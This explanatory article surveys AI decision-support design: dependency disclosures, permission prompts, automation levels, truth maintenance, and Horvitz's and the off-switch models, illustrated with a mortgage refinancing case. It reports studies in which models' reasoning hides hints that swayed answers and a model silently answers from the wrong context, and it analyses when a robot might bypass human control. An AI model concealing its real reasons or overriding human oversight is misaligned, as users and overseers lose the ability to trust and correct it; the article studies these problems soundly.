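# AI decision-support interfaces that show what their advice depends on and leave the choice to people

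## What these interfaces do and what can go wrong

A decision-support system is software that helps a person choose by supplying information, ranking the options or recommending one. Research on such systems goes back to the 1970s, when most of them served specialists such as doctors. Today the adviser is often a general-purpose AI assistant, and the person asking may know little about the subject. Most research on these systems uses a simple model in which the AI makes a recommendation, perhaps with an explanation, and the person accepts or ignores it. Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) call this the conventional model in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*.

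Some designers want people to make their own choice rather than just answer yes or no, and they use three main devices for this. A dependency disclosure shows which beliefs and inferences the advice rests on. An authority signal shows how far to believe the AI, or what the AI is entitled to decide. A permission request holds back an action until the person allows or refuses it.

### Advice about a mortgage

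Suppose a homeowner asks an AI assistant whether to refinance, which means paying off the current mortgage with a new, cheaper one. Refinancing costs $4,000 in fees and saves $100 a month, so it takes 40 months to recover the fees. An owner who sells after two years loses $1,600 overall, while one who stays ten years comes out $8,000 ahead. This owner hasn't told the assistant how long the family will stay, but mentioned earlier that their daughter had just started at the school down the road. The assistant has inferred from this that they will stay for several years.

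The calculation is a simplified version of one in the Federal Reserve Board's *A Consumer's Guide to Mortgage Financings*. In the Board's worksheet, cutting the interest rate on a $200,000 loan from 6% to 5% lowers the monthly payment from $1,199 to $1,073. That saves $126 a month, or $91 after tax, so fees of $2,500 take 27 months to recover. The Board tells people who expect to move within a few years to do this calculation before they commit. It also warns about "no-cost" loans, in which the lender recovers the fees through a higher interest rate or a larger debt.

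People already take such questions to chatbots. In August 2026 the loan marketplace LendingTree launched a ChatGPT plug-in for mortgage and refinancing rates (PYMNTS, *LendingTree Connects ChatGPT Conversations to Its Financial Services Marketplace*, 2026). Users can enter an estimated credit score, their state and the loan amount, then compare offers on the company's site. Those details help a lot in estimating a rate, but they aren't enough to decide whether to refinance, because that depends on how long the borrower will stay in the home.

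Here is the assistant's advice in its barest form:

> Refinance now. The new loan will save you $100 a month.

This is a recommendation: an option that an AI system puts forward as the one to take. The saving may be perfectly accurate. But the owner has no way to see that the advice hangs on a guess about the family's plans. Compare:

> By the lender's quote, refinancing costs $4,000 and saves $100 a month, so it pays off if you stay at least 40 months. You haven't told me how long you plan to stay. I assumed several years because your daughter has just started at the local school. Is that right? If so, shall I file the application? I won't send anything to the lender unless you say yes.

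The second message discloses a dependency, meaning a belief, piece of data or inference without which the recommendation would change or lose its support. The fees and the monthly saving are dependencies too, but the length of stay is the one the owner knows most about and the assistant least. An owner with a job offer in another city can overturn the advice in one sentence without understanding mortgage finance. Ideally, then, the interface should also let people correct what it discloses.

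The message also carries two kinds of authority signal. It shows which figure comes from a lender's quote and which is a guess, so the owner can judge how far to believe each, and it leaves the decision to the owner, who is entitled to make it. The closing question is the permission request. Permission matters here because, according to the Board, a borrower may owe the application fee even if the lender turns the loan down. That fee was between $75 and $300 when the Board last updated the guide, in 2008.

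A designer can include any of these features without the others. If an interface showed only the recommendation, with "File the application? Yes / No" under it, the owner could reject the advice but wouldn't know when to.

### Reliance, authorship and action

A person taking advice from an AI can over-rely on it, by accepting wrong advice, or under-rely on it, by rejecting right advice. Radovan, in *Interactions between AI decision support systems and human JDM* (judgement and decision-making), describes the same two errors in terms of attention. The over-reliant person adopts a suggestion without considering that it might be mistaken, and the under-reliant person gives it too little weight, often after seeing the AI make errors. The definitions based on outcomes are easier to measure, because an experimenter who knows the correct answers can count the errors. In the mortgage case, nobody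 knows the correct answer, because the same advice is right for an owner who stays and wrong for one who leaves, and whether the owner stays depends partly on their own intentions.

A person can avoid both errors and still not make the choice their own. An owner who clicks "yes" on the bare recommendation, and then happens to stay for ten years, has accepted good advice without considering the question it depended on. Authorship means that a choice comes from the person's own reasons and judgement, beyond merely having their approval. The word echoes Koralus (2025), who in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* wants AI systems that let people remain "authors of our own judgments". Koralus sees two dangers. People who refuse help from AI may become ineffective as their choices multiply and grow more complicated, and people who accept it on the wrong terms may find that the priorities guiding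 their lives no longer come from them. A design that protected authorship by making every decision exhausting would only replace the second danger with the first.

It also matters who carries out the choice. If the owner has to file the application, the advice has no effect until they do, and the paperwork gives them several more chances to notice that the calculations assume a long stay. If the assistant files it, those chances disappear, and a single click may be the last point at which anyone checks. An AI system that takes actions with software tools, such as sending mail or running commands, is an agent. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines agents similarly, as software systems containing one or more AI models that operate in an environment and take actions within it.

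They also distinguish what an agent can do from how independently it works. An agent limited to a calculator can run all day unsupervised, while one with access to a browser, a file system and a bank account may have to consult its user before every step. On this view, the developer decides whether an agent asks for permission, and greater skill alone doesn't make asking unnecessary. People can still rely too much on an agent when they remain in control. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and measures, lists over-reliance as a risk for people who use agents at Level 1 autonomy.

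### Two precedents from the 1970s

MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s, was an early and very literal example of an interface that shows what its advice depends on. It used rules supplied by specialists to help doctors identify the bacteria behind an infection and choose a treatment. One rule was, in effect, that if the organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test) and round, there is strongly suggestive evidence, with a weight of 0.8, that it is *Neisseria*. The program worked backwards from the goal of identifying the organism, trying rules and prompting the doctor for any facts they required.

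A doctor using MYCIN could interrupt it with a question. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a session in which MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the user types WHY. The program replies that the answer will help determine the organism's category. It lists what it has already established (gram-negative, rod-shaped, able to live with or without oxygen) and prints the rule it is trying to apply: if the patient did *not* catch the infection in hospital, the organism probably belongs to the enterobacteria. If the user types WHY again, the program explains why it needs the category.

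HOW goes the other way, from a statement down to its support. When the user asks how the program established the organism's need for oxygen, it cites a rule and the weights the rule gave to two possibilities. For the stain result, which the user entered, it prints "You said so [question 11]."

The mortgage assistant should give its user a reply like that last one about the length of stay, but its honest reply would be "you didn't say so; I inferred it". MYCIN could distinguish what the user had told it from what it had inferred because it recorded every goal, every rule it tried and every question it asked, and it composed its answers from that record.

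The permission request has a precedent in engineering. In 1978, Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* reviewed how people remotely operate underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. It proposed ten levels of automation, which, according to O'Reilly's *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, were meant to counter the popular notion that a system is either automated or it isn't. The levels below, illustrated here with the mortgage assistant, follow the condensed version reprinted in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011).

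| Level | What the computer does | The mortgage assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The owner does the sums and files alone |
| 2 | Lays out all the options | Lists every available loan, and the option of staying put |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few | Shows three loans |
| 4 | Suggests one | Recommends one loan and stops there |
| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if the person approves | Files after the owner says yes |
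| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Files on Friday unless the owner objects |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports | Files and notifies the owner |
| 8 | Acts, and reports when the person asks | Files; the owner has to ask |
| 9 | Acts, and reports if it decides to | Files, and may or may not mention it |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | Files whatever the owner says |

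At level 5, the system asks permission before acting, so an owner who ignores the message keeps the old mortgage. At level 6, it acts unless the owner objects, so ignoring the message results in an application for a new mortgage.

The scale became far more influential than its purpose warranted. Johnson and colleagues note that the original table covered only "a single elemental decisive step", and that later researchers applied it to whole systems of people and machines. They also object that it mixes deciding with acting, and that its levels are not truly in order. If the computer filters the options and the person has no other way to learn what they are, the computer may have more influence than its low level suggests. For example, a level 3 assistant that leaves the cheapest loan off its list of three considerably affects the outcome even though it doesn't recommend a loan.

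Their remedy is to ask what each party needs from the other at each step. To approve an action, they say, a person needs the computer to provide the proposed action, the reasoning behind the decision and a level of confidence. That is close to what the second mortgage message provides, and it explains why a permission request alone is a weak safeguard.

Scales of this kind are still in use. Feng and colleagues name five levels after the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which sorts companies' in-house agents by risk, adopts those levels and traces the idea back to Sheridan and Verplank.

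### How the designs fail

Explanations can persuade users without informing them. Scott and colleagues begin their account of MYCIN by suggesting that people are more likely to accept a program that can explain itself. Darlington, writing about similar rule-based advisers, notes that explanations can lead users to follow the advice more closely, which is good only when the advice is right.

The reasons shown may also not be the real ones. For example, the assistant might cite the daughter's school when a marketplace's ranking of lenders actually decided the result. This is hard to catch with neural networks because, as Radovan explains, even a user who can inspect the model's parameters often cannot tell why it made a given suggestion.

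Permission requests fail when nobody reads them, and a long run of prompts can wear attention down until "yes" becomes a reflex (approval fatigue).

Finally, an interface meant to help people can override what they want. This is paternalism when it is done for their own good and without their consent. The experiment in *Give Me a Choice* (2024) included a mild version. Participants monitoring drones had six responses to an emergency, and in three of the four conditions the interface greyed out those the AI would not recommend, so participants could not select them.

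### Four kinds of evidence

Formal and philosophical theory can establish what follows from stated assumptions, such as when an agent does better to ask than to act, or what conditions a choice must meet to count as the person's own. Whether real owners read the message is an empirical question that theory cannot settle.

Controlled experiments, in which researchers randomly assign people to different interfaces and compare the results, give the best evidence of cause and effect. But Sivaraman and colleagues observe that these studies often use simplified decisions with a fixed set of choices, and that explanations have had mixed effects on reliance and performance across studies. Participants labelling practice cases for a small fee also have less at stake than a family making a $4,000 decision.

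Records of deployed products come from people doing their own work, sometimes in very large numbers, and can show how often users approve what an agent proposes. However, a user who approves nearly everything may have an excellent agent or may have stopped looking, and the log looks the same either way. Interviews and surveys help here because researchers can ask people what they understood, what they wanted and what annoyed them. But people don't always describe their own habits accurately, and someone who sincerely reports checking every prompt may not do so when they are busy.

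## How a system can record and report what its advice rests on

MYCIN could answer WHY and HOW because it kept a log of the rules it applied and the questions it asked. If the user keeps adding facts, a system must also work out which of its earlier conclusions no longer hold. Researchers call programs that do this truth maintenance systems. Despite the name, these programs keep beliefs consistent with the reasons recorded for them but cannot check whether those beliefs are true.

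### Storing a reason for every belief

The classic design, from Jon Doyle's *A Truth Maintenance System* (1979), splits the work between two programs. A problem solver draws the inferences, and the truth maintenance system stores each one as a justification, which links a belief to the beliefs that led to it. In de Kleer's outline of the design (*An Assumption-based TMS*, 1986), the simplest kind of justification has an "inlist" and an "outlist". It is valid as long as the system accepts everything on the inlist and nothing on the outlist. A belief is "in" if it has at least one valid justification and "out" otherwise.

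The outlist allows for default assumptions, which hold until there is evidence against them. In the mortgage case, the belief that the family will stay for at least 40 months might have "the daughter has just started at the local school" on its inlist and "the family plans to move" on its outlist. The advice to refinance would have both the long stay and the $100 monthly saving on its inlist. Suppose the owner now mentions accepting a job in another city.

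1. The problem solver adds "the family plans to move", with the owner's statement as the justification.
2. That belief is on the outlist for the long stay, so the justification for the long stay is no longer valid. The long stay has no other justification and goes out.
3. The advice has now lost an item on its inlist. It goes out too, unless it has another valid justification.
4. The school and the monthly saving stay in, because neither depended on the family's plans.

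If the job falls through, the system uses the same links to restore the advice without any new calculation. When the system stops accepting a belief, the belief has lost its support but hasn't necessarily been shown to be false. For example, an assistant that no longer accepts "refinancing will pay off" doesn't yet have grounds for saying that it won't.

Doyle's system also does not count circular reasoning as support. A homeowner might reason that refinancing makes the house cheaper to keep, so the family will stay, so refinancing will pay off. Each step looks reasonable, but the belief that the family will stay and the belief that refinancing will pay off rest only on each other, so the system marks both as out.

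The main drawback is that the system works with only one consistent set of beliefs at a time. It can advise an owner who stays or an owner who leaves, but it can't compare the two cases, as someone undecided about moving would want. De Kleer ran into this problem while writing programs to find faults in electronic circuits, where he needed to compare contradictory explanations. He says frustration led him to develop an alternative.

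### Labelling advice with its assumptions

De Kleer's system keeps the justifications and adds a label to every conclusion. A justification records only the step just before the conclusion. The label goes all the way back, and lists the sets of assumptions from which the conclusion follows. Take three assumptions about the mortgage:

- **S:** the new loan really does save $100 a month.
- **T:** the owner stays at least 40 months.
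- **R:** the lender refunds the $4,000 in fees if the owner sells early.

The size of the fee can count as settled, since the lender has quoted it. If S and T hold, the savings cover the fees. If S and R hold, the owner comes out ahead whenever they sell. So the advice has this label:

Label(refinance) = {{S, T}, {S, R}}

De Kleer requires a label to have four properties, and each one guards against a different kind of misleading disclosure.

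- **Soundness:** the conclusion follows from every set in the label. {T} can't appear alone, because a long stay is no help if the new loan saves nothing.
- **Completeness:** every consistent set of assumptions that supports the conclusion contains one of the listed sets. A label with only {S, T} would make the long stay look indispensable.
- **Minimality:** no listed set contains another. {S, T, R} also supports the advice, but it is redundant because {S, T} is enough.
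- **Consistency:** no listed set contains a contradiction. If T clashes with another assumption, such as the owner starting a job abroad next spring, the system records the pair as a "nogood" and rejects any set that includes both.

To find out whether the advice stands, the system checks whether the user currently accepts every assumption in at least one of the label's sets.

| Assumptions the owner accepts | Sets that fit | Does the advice have support? |
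|---|---|---|
| S, T, R | {S, T} and {S, R} | Yes |
| S, T | {S, T} | Yes |
| S, R | {S, R} | Yes |
| T, R | None | No |
| S | None | No |

The monthly saving is essential because it is in both sets, so nothing supports the advice without it. The length of stay is replaceable because the refund can take its place. In general, the essential assumptions are those in the intersection of all the sets, which here is {S}.

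A replaceable assumption can still be decisive. If this lender offers no refund, the owner accepts only S and T, and losing T overturns the advice just as surely as losing S. An interface therefore has to look at the assumptions in force as well as the label. It can remove each one in turn and see whether any set survives, then try removing them in pairs. With all three in force, there are two minimal ways to overturn the advice: give up S, or give up T and R together. The assistant could put that in ordinary language:

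> This advice depends on the $100 monthly saving. If that figure is wrong, I'll need to redo the sums. You don't have to stay 40 months, because this lender refunds the fees if you sell early. If you might move, it's worth checking that the refund is in the contract.

"Redo the sums" is the right promise because refinancing might still be sensible if the true saving were $80 a month. The owner would then recover the fees in 50 months instead of 40. The label shows that the old argument has failed, and the problem solver has to look for a new one.

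Labels have limits. The truth maintenance system treats each statement as a single symbol and doesn't analyze its content, so it would process "the daughter likes her school, therefore interest rates will fall" as readily as the 40-month calculation. It also doesn't represent the weight of evidence, since an assumption either belongs to a set or doesn't. With *n* assumptions there are up to 2ⁿ combinations to consider, which is over a million for 20 assumptions. Labels avoid listing them all, but a label can still grow too long to read, and then the designer must choose what to show.

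### Why language models keep no such record

A language model answers by continuing the text it is given, and it has no built-in record linking each conclusion to its premises. When a user withdraws a premise, the original statement usually stays in the conversation, followed by a newer one telling the model to disregard it. The model's earlier answer also stays and may influence the next one.

Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, tested how a model responds when a fact supporting an answer is withdrawn. In their simplest task, the model had to choose the candidate with priority, or the one with the highest score if nobody had priority. Candidate B had priority and was chosen. The researchers then withdrew the priority. In half the cases, B also had the highest score and was still the right answer. In the other half, another candidate had the highest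 score, so the right answer changed.

All ten models answered the initial question correctly. After a reason was withdrawn, they were right 93.1% of the time when the answer should change, but only 46.7% when it should stay the same. They often dropped the conclusion even though another reason still supported it. The mortgage assistant would make the same mistake if the owner said "forget what I said about staying" and it dropped its advice, even though the lender would refund the fees.

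Asking the models for a short explanation before the answer raised the 46.7% figure to 74.5%. Telling them to review the remaining evidence added only 3.2 percentage points on average across four tasks in the five models given this instruction. Training on examples of a task produced large gains on that task and smaller, less reliable gains on others. These were open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading commercial systems, so the exact rates probably don't carry over, but the missing record is common to models of every size.

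Ordinary prose makes it harder for readers to check what a claim rests on. In *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*, Ma (2026) argues that a scientific paper puts a network of claims, evidence and assumptions into a single reading order, and that every reviewer must then reconstruct the network to check the paper. Ma proposes that authors publish the network alongside the paper, as a "blueprint" whose links show what supports or contradicts what, so that they do this work once for all readers. This is so far a proposal with a prototype, but the argument applies equally to a page of fluent advice from a chatbot.

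### Building the record around the model

One way to get a record is to recover the assumptions from the model's output. *AssumptionMiner* (Wu, 2026) does this for code, where a short request leaves many choices open. A model asked for a login system might protect the passwords with MD5, which is no longer secure, and include no note about it. Wu counts something as an implicit assumption if the request doesn't state it, the code behaves as if it were true, and a different choice would also satisfy the request but make the code behave differently. Under this definition, anyone can check an assumption by looking at the code, without knowing what happened inside the model.

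AssumptionMiner gives the request and the code to a language model, which lists the choices made in the code and the alternatives to each. Other software then links each choice to the lines that carry it out. The developer sees the choices on cards next to the program and can edit one, for example by changing "MD5" to a stronger method, then press a button to rewrite only the linked lines.

Wu tested the system on 180 programming tasks containing 676 assumptions, or nearly four for every 11-line program. The best combination of open models scored 0.816 out of 1 on F1, a measure that balances how many of the assumptions a system finds against how many of its reports are correct. For this score, a report only had to name the right category, such as error handling. When the description also had to identify the same decision as the reference answer, the score fell to 0.662. GPT-4o scored higher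 by both standards, but it had also written the reference answers, which two developers checked for 30 of the tasks.

Finding the right lines was harder. On the human-checked tasks, the standard version found them for 57% of assumptions, slightly fewer than simple keyword matching (61%), though it selected narrower regions. A version that used a language model for this step found them for 64%.

When revising programs, AssumptionMiner changed less code than any of the alternatives, but only 83.3% of its revised programs compiled, compared with 100% for methods that let the model rewrite freely. The main cause was that changing one part of a program broke another. For example, after a switch to a new password method, other code still expected the old one. Step 3 of Doyle's procedure addresses this kind of problem by withdrawing beliefs that depended on a lost one. AssumptionMiner links assumptions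 to code but doesn't recheck the other links after a change. Wu also didn't test the cards with developers, so user studies are needed to find out whether editable assumptions help people.

In the system described in *Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a language model sorts each remark in a conversation into one or more of eight operations, such as observing, hypothesising or revising. An ordinary program uses the results to maintain a map of what each claim rests on. When someone withdraws a premise, the program follows the links and flags every conclusion that depended on it, directly or indirectly. In one scenario, a team chooses a document-editing technology based on three assumptions, one of which later fails. The program has to flag that decision without flagging an unrelated one about access control. The user's message names the decision, the failed assumption and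 the ones that remain.

A system has to follow indirect links to reliably find every affected step. In 64 test cases with known dependencies, checking only direct dependants found every affected step in 13 cases, while following the whole chain found them all in all 64. GPT-4o also got all 64 right when it saw only the relevant chain, and 61 when it saw the entire case file. The map adds speed and a guarantee that no affected step is missed, provided that the map is right, and the language model is the most likely source of errors in it. In a 13-turn conversation between engineers, the best model identified every operation in a turn correctly only 63% of the time, even with the most helpful instructions.

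The map also treats everything recorded under one argument as jointly necessary. If S, T and R were recorded as supports for the mortgage advice, the system would flag the advice as ungrounded when T was lost, even though S and R were enough to support it. To avoid this, the system would have to record the refund as a separate argument for refinancing. De Kleer's labels handle such alternatives automatically.

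Users seldom say that a premise no longer holds. For example, they may mention a job offer while asking about something else. *TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a saved train recommendation that becomes useless when the destination changes, although nobody mentions the train. The paper's software is for an agent that returns to a team after its teammates have changed things. The software first searches broadly for events that might have undermined a stored item, then uses a stricter check to decide whether each one did.

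On a benchmark where facts change without anyone saying so, TRACE reached 52%, 89% and 54% accuracy with three different models, while the best of five simpler methods reached 30%, 70% and 27%. TRACE processed about 2.3 times as much text as the less compute-intensive of those methods. In a smaller comparison, a method that reorganises its memory whenever new information arrives scored 81% against TRACE's 59%, but it processed four times as much text as TRACE. When someone had explicitly replaced the old fact, TRACE brought no consistent gain.

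Even a user's deliberate correction may not last. Many assistants keep a memory that the user can see but assemble the input for each new answer from several places, so an item deleted in one place can return from another. In *Transfiver*, Park, Yoon and Lim (2026) propose that a system should have a single lasting state from which the model computes its answers. The model updates this state during the conversation, and the user can open an entry and rewrite, retire or restore it.

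Researchers compared omitting an outdated value from the model's text with retiring it in the shared state, using 44 cases from real conversations in which a user had stated one value and later replaced it. Omitting the old value for one answer worked for that answer, but the value came back on the next turn in 31 of the 44 cases. When it was retired, it never came back. Across three small models, accuracy on that next turn was 66–70% with retirement and 43–52% with omission. The difference in how often the value returned is partly true by definition, since omitting a value from the text leaves it in the shared state. The result is still a useful warning, because both actions look the same to the user at the time.

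The test version of Transfiver is far from a working adviser. It stores simple entries without recording which depend on which, and it has not yet been extended to free-form language. In a separate laboratory test, the researchers removed all the facts belonging to one context and then asked the model about them. In nine of ten runs, it answered from a different context and did not report that the supporting facts were missing. A mortgage assistant with that fault would replace a withdrawn assumption with another without telling the user.

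### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Language models can also write out their reasons, and many now produce a chain of thought, a passage of step-by-step reasoning before the answer. A chain of thought works as a disclosure of what the advice depends on only if it is faithful, meaning that the reasons in it are the ones that actually produced the answer.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what their answers depend on. They asked models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured option A. If the hint changed a model's answer, the answer depended on it, and a faithful chain of thought should have mentioned it. On average, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases, and DeepSeek R1 in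 39%.

Those percentages cover only the cases in which the hint made a difference. They mean that when something improper had influenced an answer, the reader usually couldn't find it in the reasoning, not that three quarters of Claude's explanations were false.

Later researchers have tightened the method. *CRoS* (2026) uses only questions that the model gets right without help, and hints that point to a wrong answer, so if the model switches its answer, the hint is very likely the cause. It also replaces multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones, since a model could pick option A by chance. A second model then judges whether the reasoning explicitly acknowledges the hint's influence. The judge in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) also accepts reasoning that merely refers to the supplied answer, so rates from different studies can't safely be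 compared.

That paper also helps explain when stated reasoning is informative. It repeats a 2025 experiment by Emmons and colleagues on eleven models, comparing hints that give the answer outright with hints that the model can use only after a calculation. A model can copy a supplied answer without leaving any trace, but when it has to calculate, the steps tend to appear in the text. The replication found this pattern across the models. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) likewise concludes from earlier work that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer. It adds that models sometimes keep producing steps long after their answer is fixed.

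This suggests that the assistant's reasoning will probably include the homeowner's 40-month calculation, because the assistant has to work it out. If the assistant prefers a lender because it was listed first, that preference requires no calculation and could easily go unmentioned, so the influences a user would most want to know about may be the easiest to leave out.

### Testing a dependency by changing it

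There is a direct way to check a disclosed dependency: change it, keep everything else the same, and see whether the advice changes. The test is best run in a new conversation, so that the earlier answer can't influence the result. For the mortgage assistant, it could look like this:

| Change to the request | What the advice should be |
|---|---|
| The owner will stay 24 months | Don't refinance (a loss of $1,600) |
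| The owner will stay 60 months | Refinance (a gain of $2,000) |
| The owner will stay 24 months, and the lender refunds the fees | Refinance (a gain of $2,400) |
| The same lenders appear in a different order | The same as before |

If the assistant's disclosure lists length of stay as a factor, but the assistant recommends refinancing whether the borrower stays 24 months or 60, the disclosure is false. The disclosure is incomplete if it leaves out the order of the lenders and changing that order changes the advice.

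Changing one assumption at a time finds the essential assumptions but misses the replaceable ones. In the refund case, either the refund or the length of stay is enough to support the advice when combined with the monthly saving. Shortening the stay while the refund is available therefore leaves the advice unchanged, and a tester might wrongly conclude that the length of stay never mattered. To find such assumptions, testers also have to change them in combination. Models can give different answers to the same question, so testers need to run each version several times, including the unchanged one.

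Researchers use the same idea to score explanations. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tests explanations in which a model proposes a small edit to the input that would change its answer, by making the edit and checking whether the answer changes. Each doubling in model size went with a rise of 12 percentage points in the share of edits that worked. Larger models' explanations also overlapped more with the reasons people gave. These results are encouraging for interfaces that show what would change the advice, although a model can correctly predict its response to an edit and still fail to mention a hint that influenced its answer.

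*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) tests an explanation by editing it instead of editing the facts. The model first answers with its own explanation in its context. It then rewrites the explanation to support a different answer, and a fresh session answers using the rewritten version. The explanation passes if the answer switches as intended. A pass shows that the model follows an explanation it is given, but it is weaker evidence that the explanation produced the original answer.

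Developers can also train models to report their reasons more faithfully. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) aims for reasoning from which a reader can predict how the model would answer if the input were different. Before training, one model cited location as a key feature of a problem, but testing it on a changed version suggested that location had little to do with its answer. In another case, the trained model gave reasons for answering "yes", said it was deferring to the user's opinion, and then answered "no". The deference is still a fault, but the user can now see it and ask for an answer without it.

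### The FDA's test for medical software

In the United States, whether medical software shows the basis of its recommendations can affect how it is regulated. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that advises health professionals does not count as a medical device and is exempt from the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) device rules. One condition is that the professional can "independently review the basis" of each recommendation and need not rely primarily on the software. In guidance revised in January 2026, the FDA recommends that developers meet this condition by explaining in plain language what the software is for, which patients and data it covers, how it reaches its recommendations and how well it has performed in validation. They should also point out when important patient information is missing. The exemption doesn't cover software that advises patients directly.

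An argument for a recommendation can be sound and verifiable without being faithful to how the model reached it. For a single decision, a doctor can check a recommended dose against the patient's chart and a published guideline, and may rightly accept it even if the model arrived at it in some other way. Faithfulness matters when the patient's kidney function gets worse and the doctor wants to know whether the recommendation will change. If the model cited kidney function but never used it, it will keep recommending the same dose.

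## Models of when an AI should ask, recommend or act

An assistant that can list the assumptions behind its advice still has to decide what to do with that advice. If the advice is to refinance a loan, for example, the assistant could file the application, ask the borrower first, only recommend refinancing, or say nothing. Mathematical models can show which option serves the person best under stated assumptions, and which facts determine the answer.

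### Horvitz's thresholds

Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) worked out when a program should act on a guess about what its user wants. Its example was LookOut, an add-on for Microsoft's Outlook email program. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule a meeting. It could then do nothing, ask the user, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment for them to check.

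Horvitz's rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of its possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Each option has two outcomes, because the user either wants an appointment or doesn't. These values are illustrative, on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best):

| | User wants an appointment | User doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.9 |
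| Do nothing | 0.5 | 1 |

Doing nothing still scores 0.5 when the user wants an appointment, because they can make one by hand. A question costs 0.1 in lost attention either way. If *g* is the probability that the user wants an appointment, the expected utilities are:

- **Act:** *g* × 1 + (1 − *g*) × 0 = *g*
- **Ask:** *g* × 0.9 + (1 − *g*) × 0.9 = 0.9
- **Do nothing:** *g* × 0.5 + (1 − *g*) × 1 = 1 − 0.5*g*

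Asking beats doing nothing when 0.9 is more than 1 − 0.5*g*, which happens once *g* passes 0.2. Acting beats asking once *g* passes 0.9. So the program should do nothing when *g* is below 0.2, ask when it is between 0.2 and 0.9, and act when it is above 0.9.

The same method gives the threshold between any two options. Call the one that does more for the user the bolder option. It adds some gain when the user wants the service and causes some loss when they don't. The two options are equally good when *g* × gain = (1 − *g*) × loss, so:

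threshold = loss / (loss + gain)

Acting rather than asking has a loss of 0.9 and a gain of 0.1, so the threshold is again 0.9. Filing a mortgage application that the owner doesn't want is far worse than opening an unwanted calendar, and asking takes only a moment, so the threshold for filing without asking would be very close to 1.

The thresholds also depend on the situation. Horvitz notes that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold for acting. He also notes that a rushed user loses more when the program fails to help, which lowers it. If the user is so busy that a question scores only 0.6, asking is never the best option. The program should then act when *g* is above two thirds and otherwise leave the user alone.

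LookOut's users could set the thresholds. The program could also do less when it was unsure. For example, if it couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the likely week and left the rest to the user.

### What a prompt is worth when the user can miss mistakes

The score of 0.9 for asking is based on the assumption that the user will answer correctly. But a user may approve a permission request that they would have refused if they had read it properly. A small extension of the model, again with illustrative numbers, can include this possibility.

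Suppose an agent's next action has a probability *p* of being unwanted, and an unwanted action costs *L*. Asking costs the user *c* in time and attention, and the user catches an unwanted action with probability *d*. For now, assume that they never refuse an action they want. The expected costs are:

- **Act without asking:** *pL*
- **Ask first:** *c* + *p*(1 − *d*)*L*

Asking is cheaper than acting without asking when *pdL* > *c*. If *p* is 0.01, *L* is $1,000 and *c* is $0.50, the expected loss from acting without asking is $10, and asking breaks even at *d* = 0.05, which means the user catches one in 20 bad actions. If a mistake costs only $50, asking breaks even only if the user catches every bad action.

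Users also refuse actions they would have wanted, perhaps because the prompt is alarming or unclear. Let *f* be the probability of refusing a wanted action and *B* the benefit lost each time. Asking now pays when:

*pdL* > *c* + (1 − *p*)*fB*

Even a low *f* matters because this example has 99 wanted actions for every unwanted one. If users refuse 5% of wanted actions, each worth $20, wrongful refusals cost an average of $0.99 per prompt, which raises the break-even value of *d* from 5% to about 15%.

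| Share of bad actions the user catches (*d*) | Loss prevented per prompt | Net value with no wrongful refusals | Net value with 5% wrongful refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.10 | −$0.40 | −$1.39 |
| 5% | $0.50 | $0.00 | −$0.99 |
| 15% | $1.50 | $1.00 | $0.01 |
| 50% | $5.00 | $4.50 | $3.51 |

The second row shows a user who refuses 5% of all requests at random and loses $0.99 per prompt. Refusing more often at random would increase the loss. A prompt's value comes from the user refusing bad actions more often than good ones, which is more likely when the prompt reads "I assumed you'll stay several years" than when it reads "File the application? Yes / No".

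The calculations so far treat each prompt as independent of the others. Suppose instead that a user catches half of all bad actions at the first prompt, and that each prompt lowers this rate by 5% of its current value. With the original figures, and if the user never refuses a good action, the 46th prompt is the first to produce a net loss.

The agent should stop asking about minor matters well before that, because each prompt also leaves the user less attention for later ones. Suppose ten routine requests, each with an expected loss of $2, are followed by a serious one with an expected loss of $100. The routine prompts prevent about $8 of losses and cost $5 in interruptions, a net gain of $3. But they also lower the user's chance of catching a mistake in the serious request from 50% to 30%, which adds $20 to the expected loss. The agent would have done better to carry out the ten routine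 actions without asking.

The right policy therefore depends heavily on *d* and how fast it falls, which only experiments on real permission prompts can measure.

### Why an uncertain robot gains by deferring

In Horvitz's model, the designer decides when the program asks. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a robot that could bypass its human would have a reason not to. The robot can take an action, propose it and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off, or switch itself off. The action is worth *U* to the human, where *U* may be negative, and switching the robot off is worth zero whoever does it. The robot aims to do what is best for the human but is unsure what *U* is.

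Suppose the mortgage assistant is in this position and estimates a 60% chance that the family will stay ten years and gain $8,000, and a 40% chance they will sell after two years and lose $1,600.

- **File without asking:** 0.6 × $8,000 − 0.4 × $1,600 = $4,160
- **Ask an owner who knows their plans:** 0.6 × $8,000 + 0.4 × $0 = $4,800

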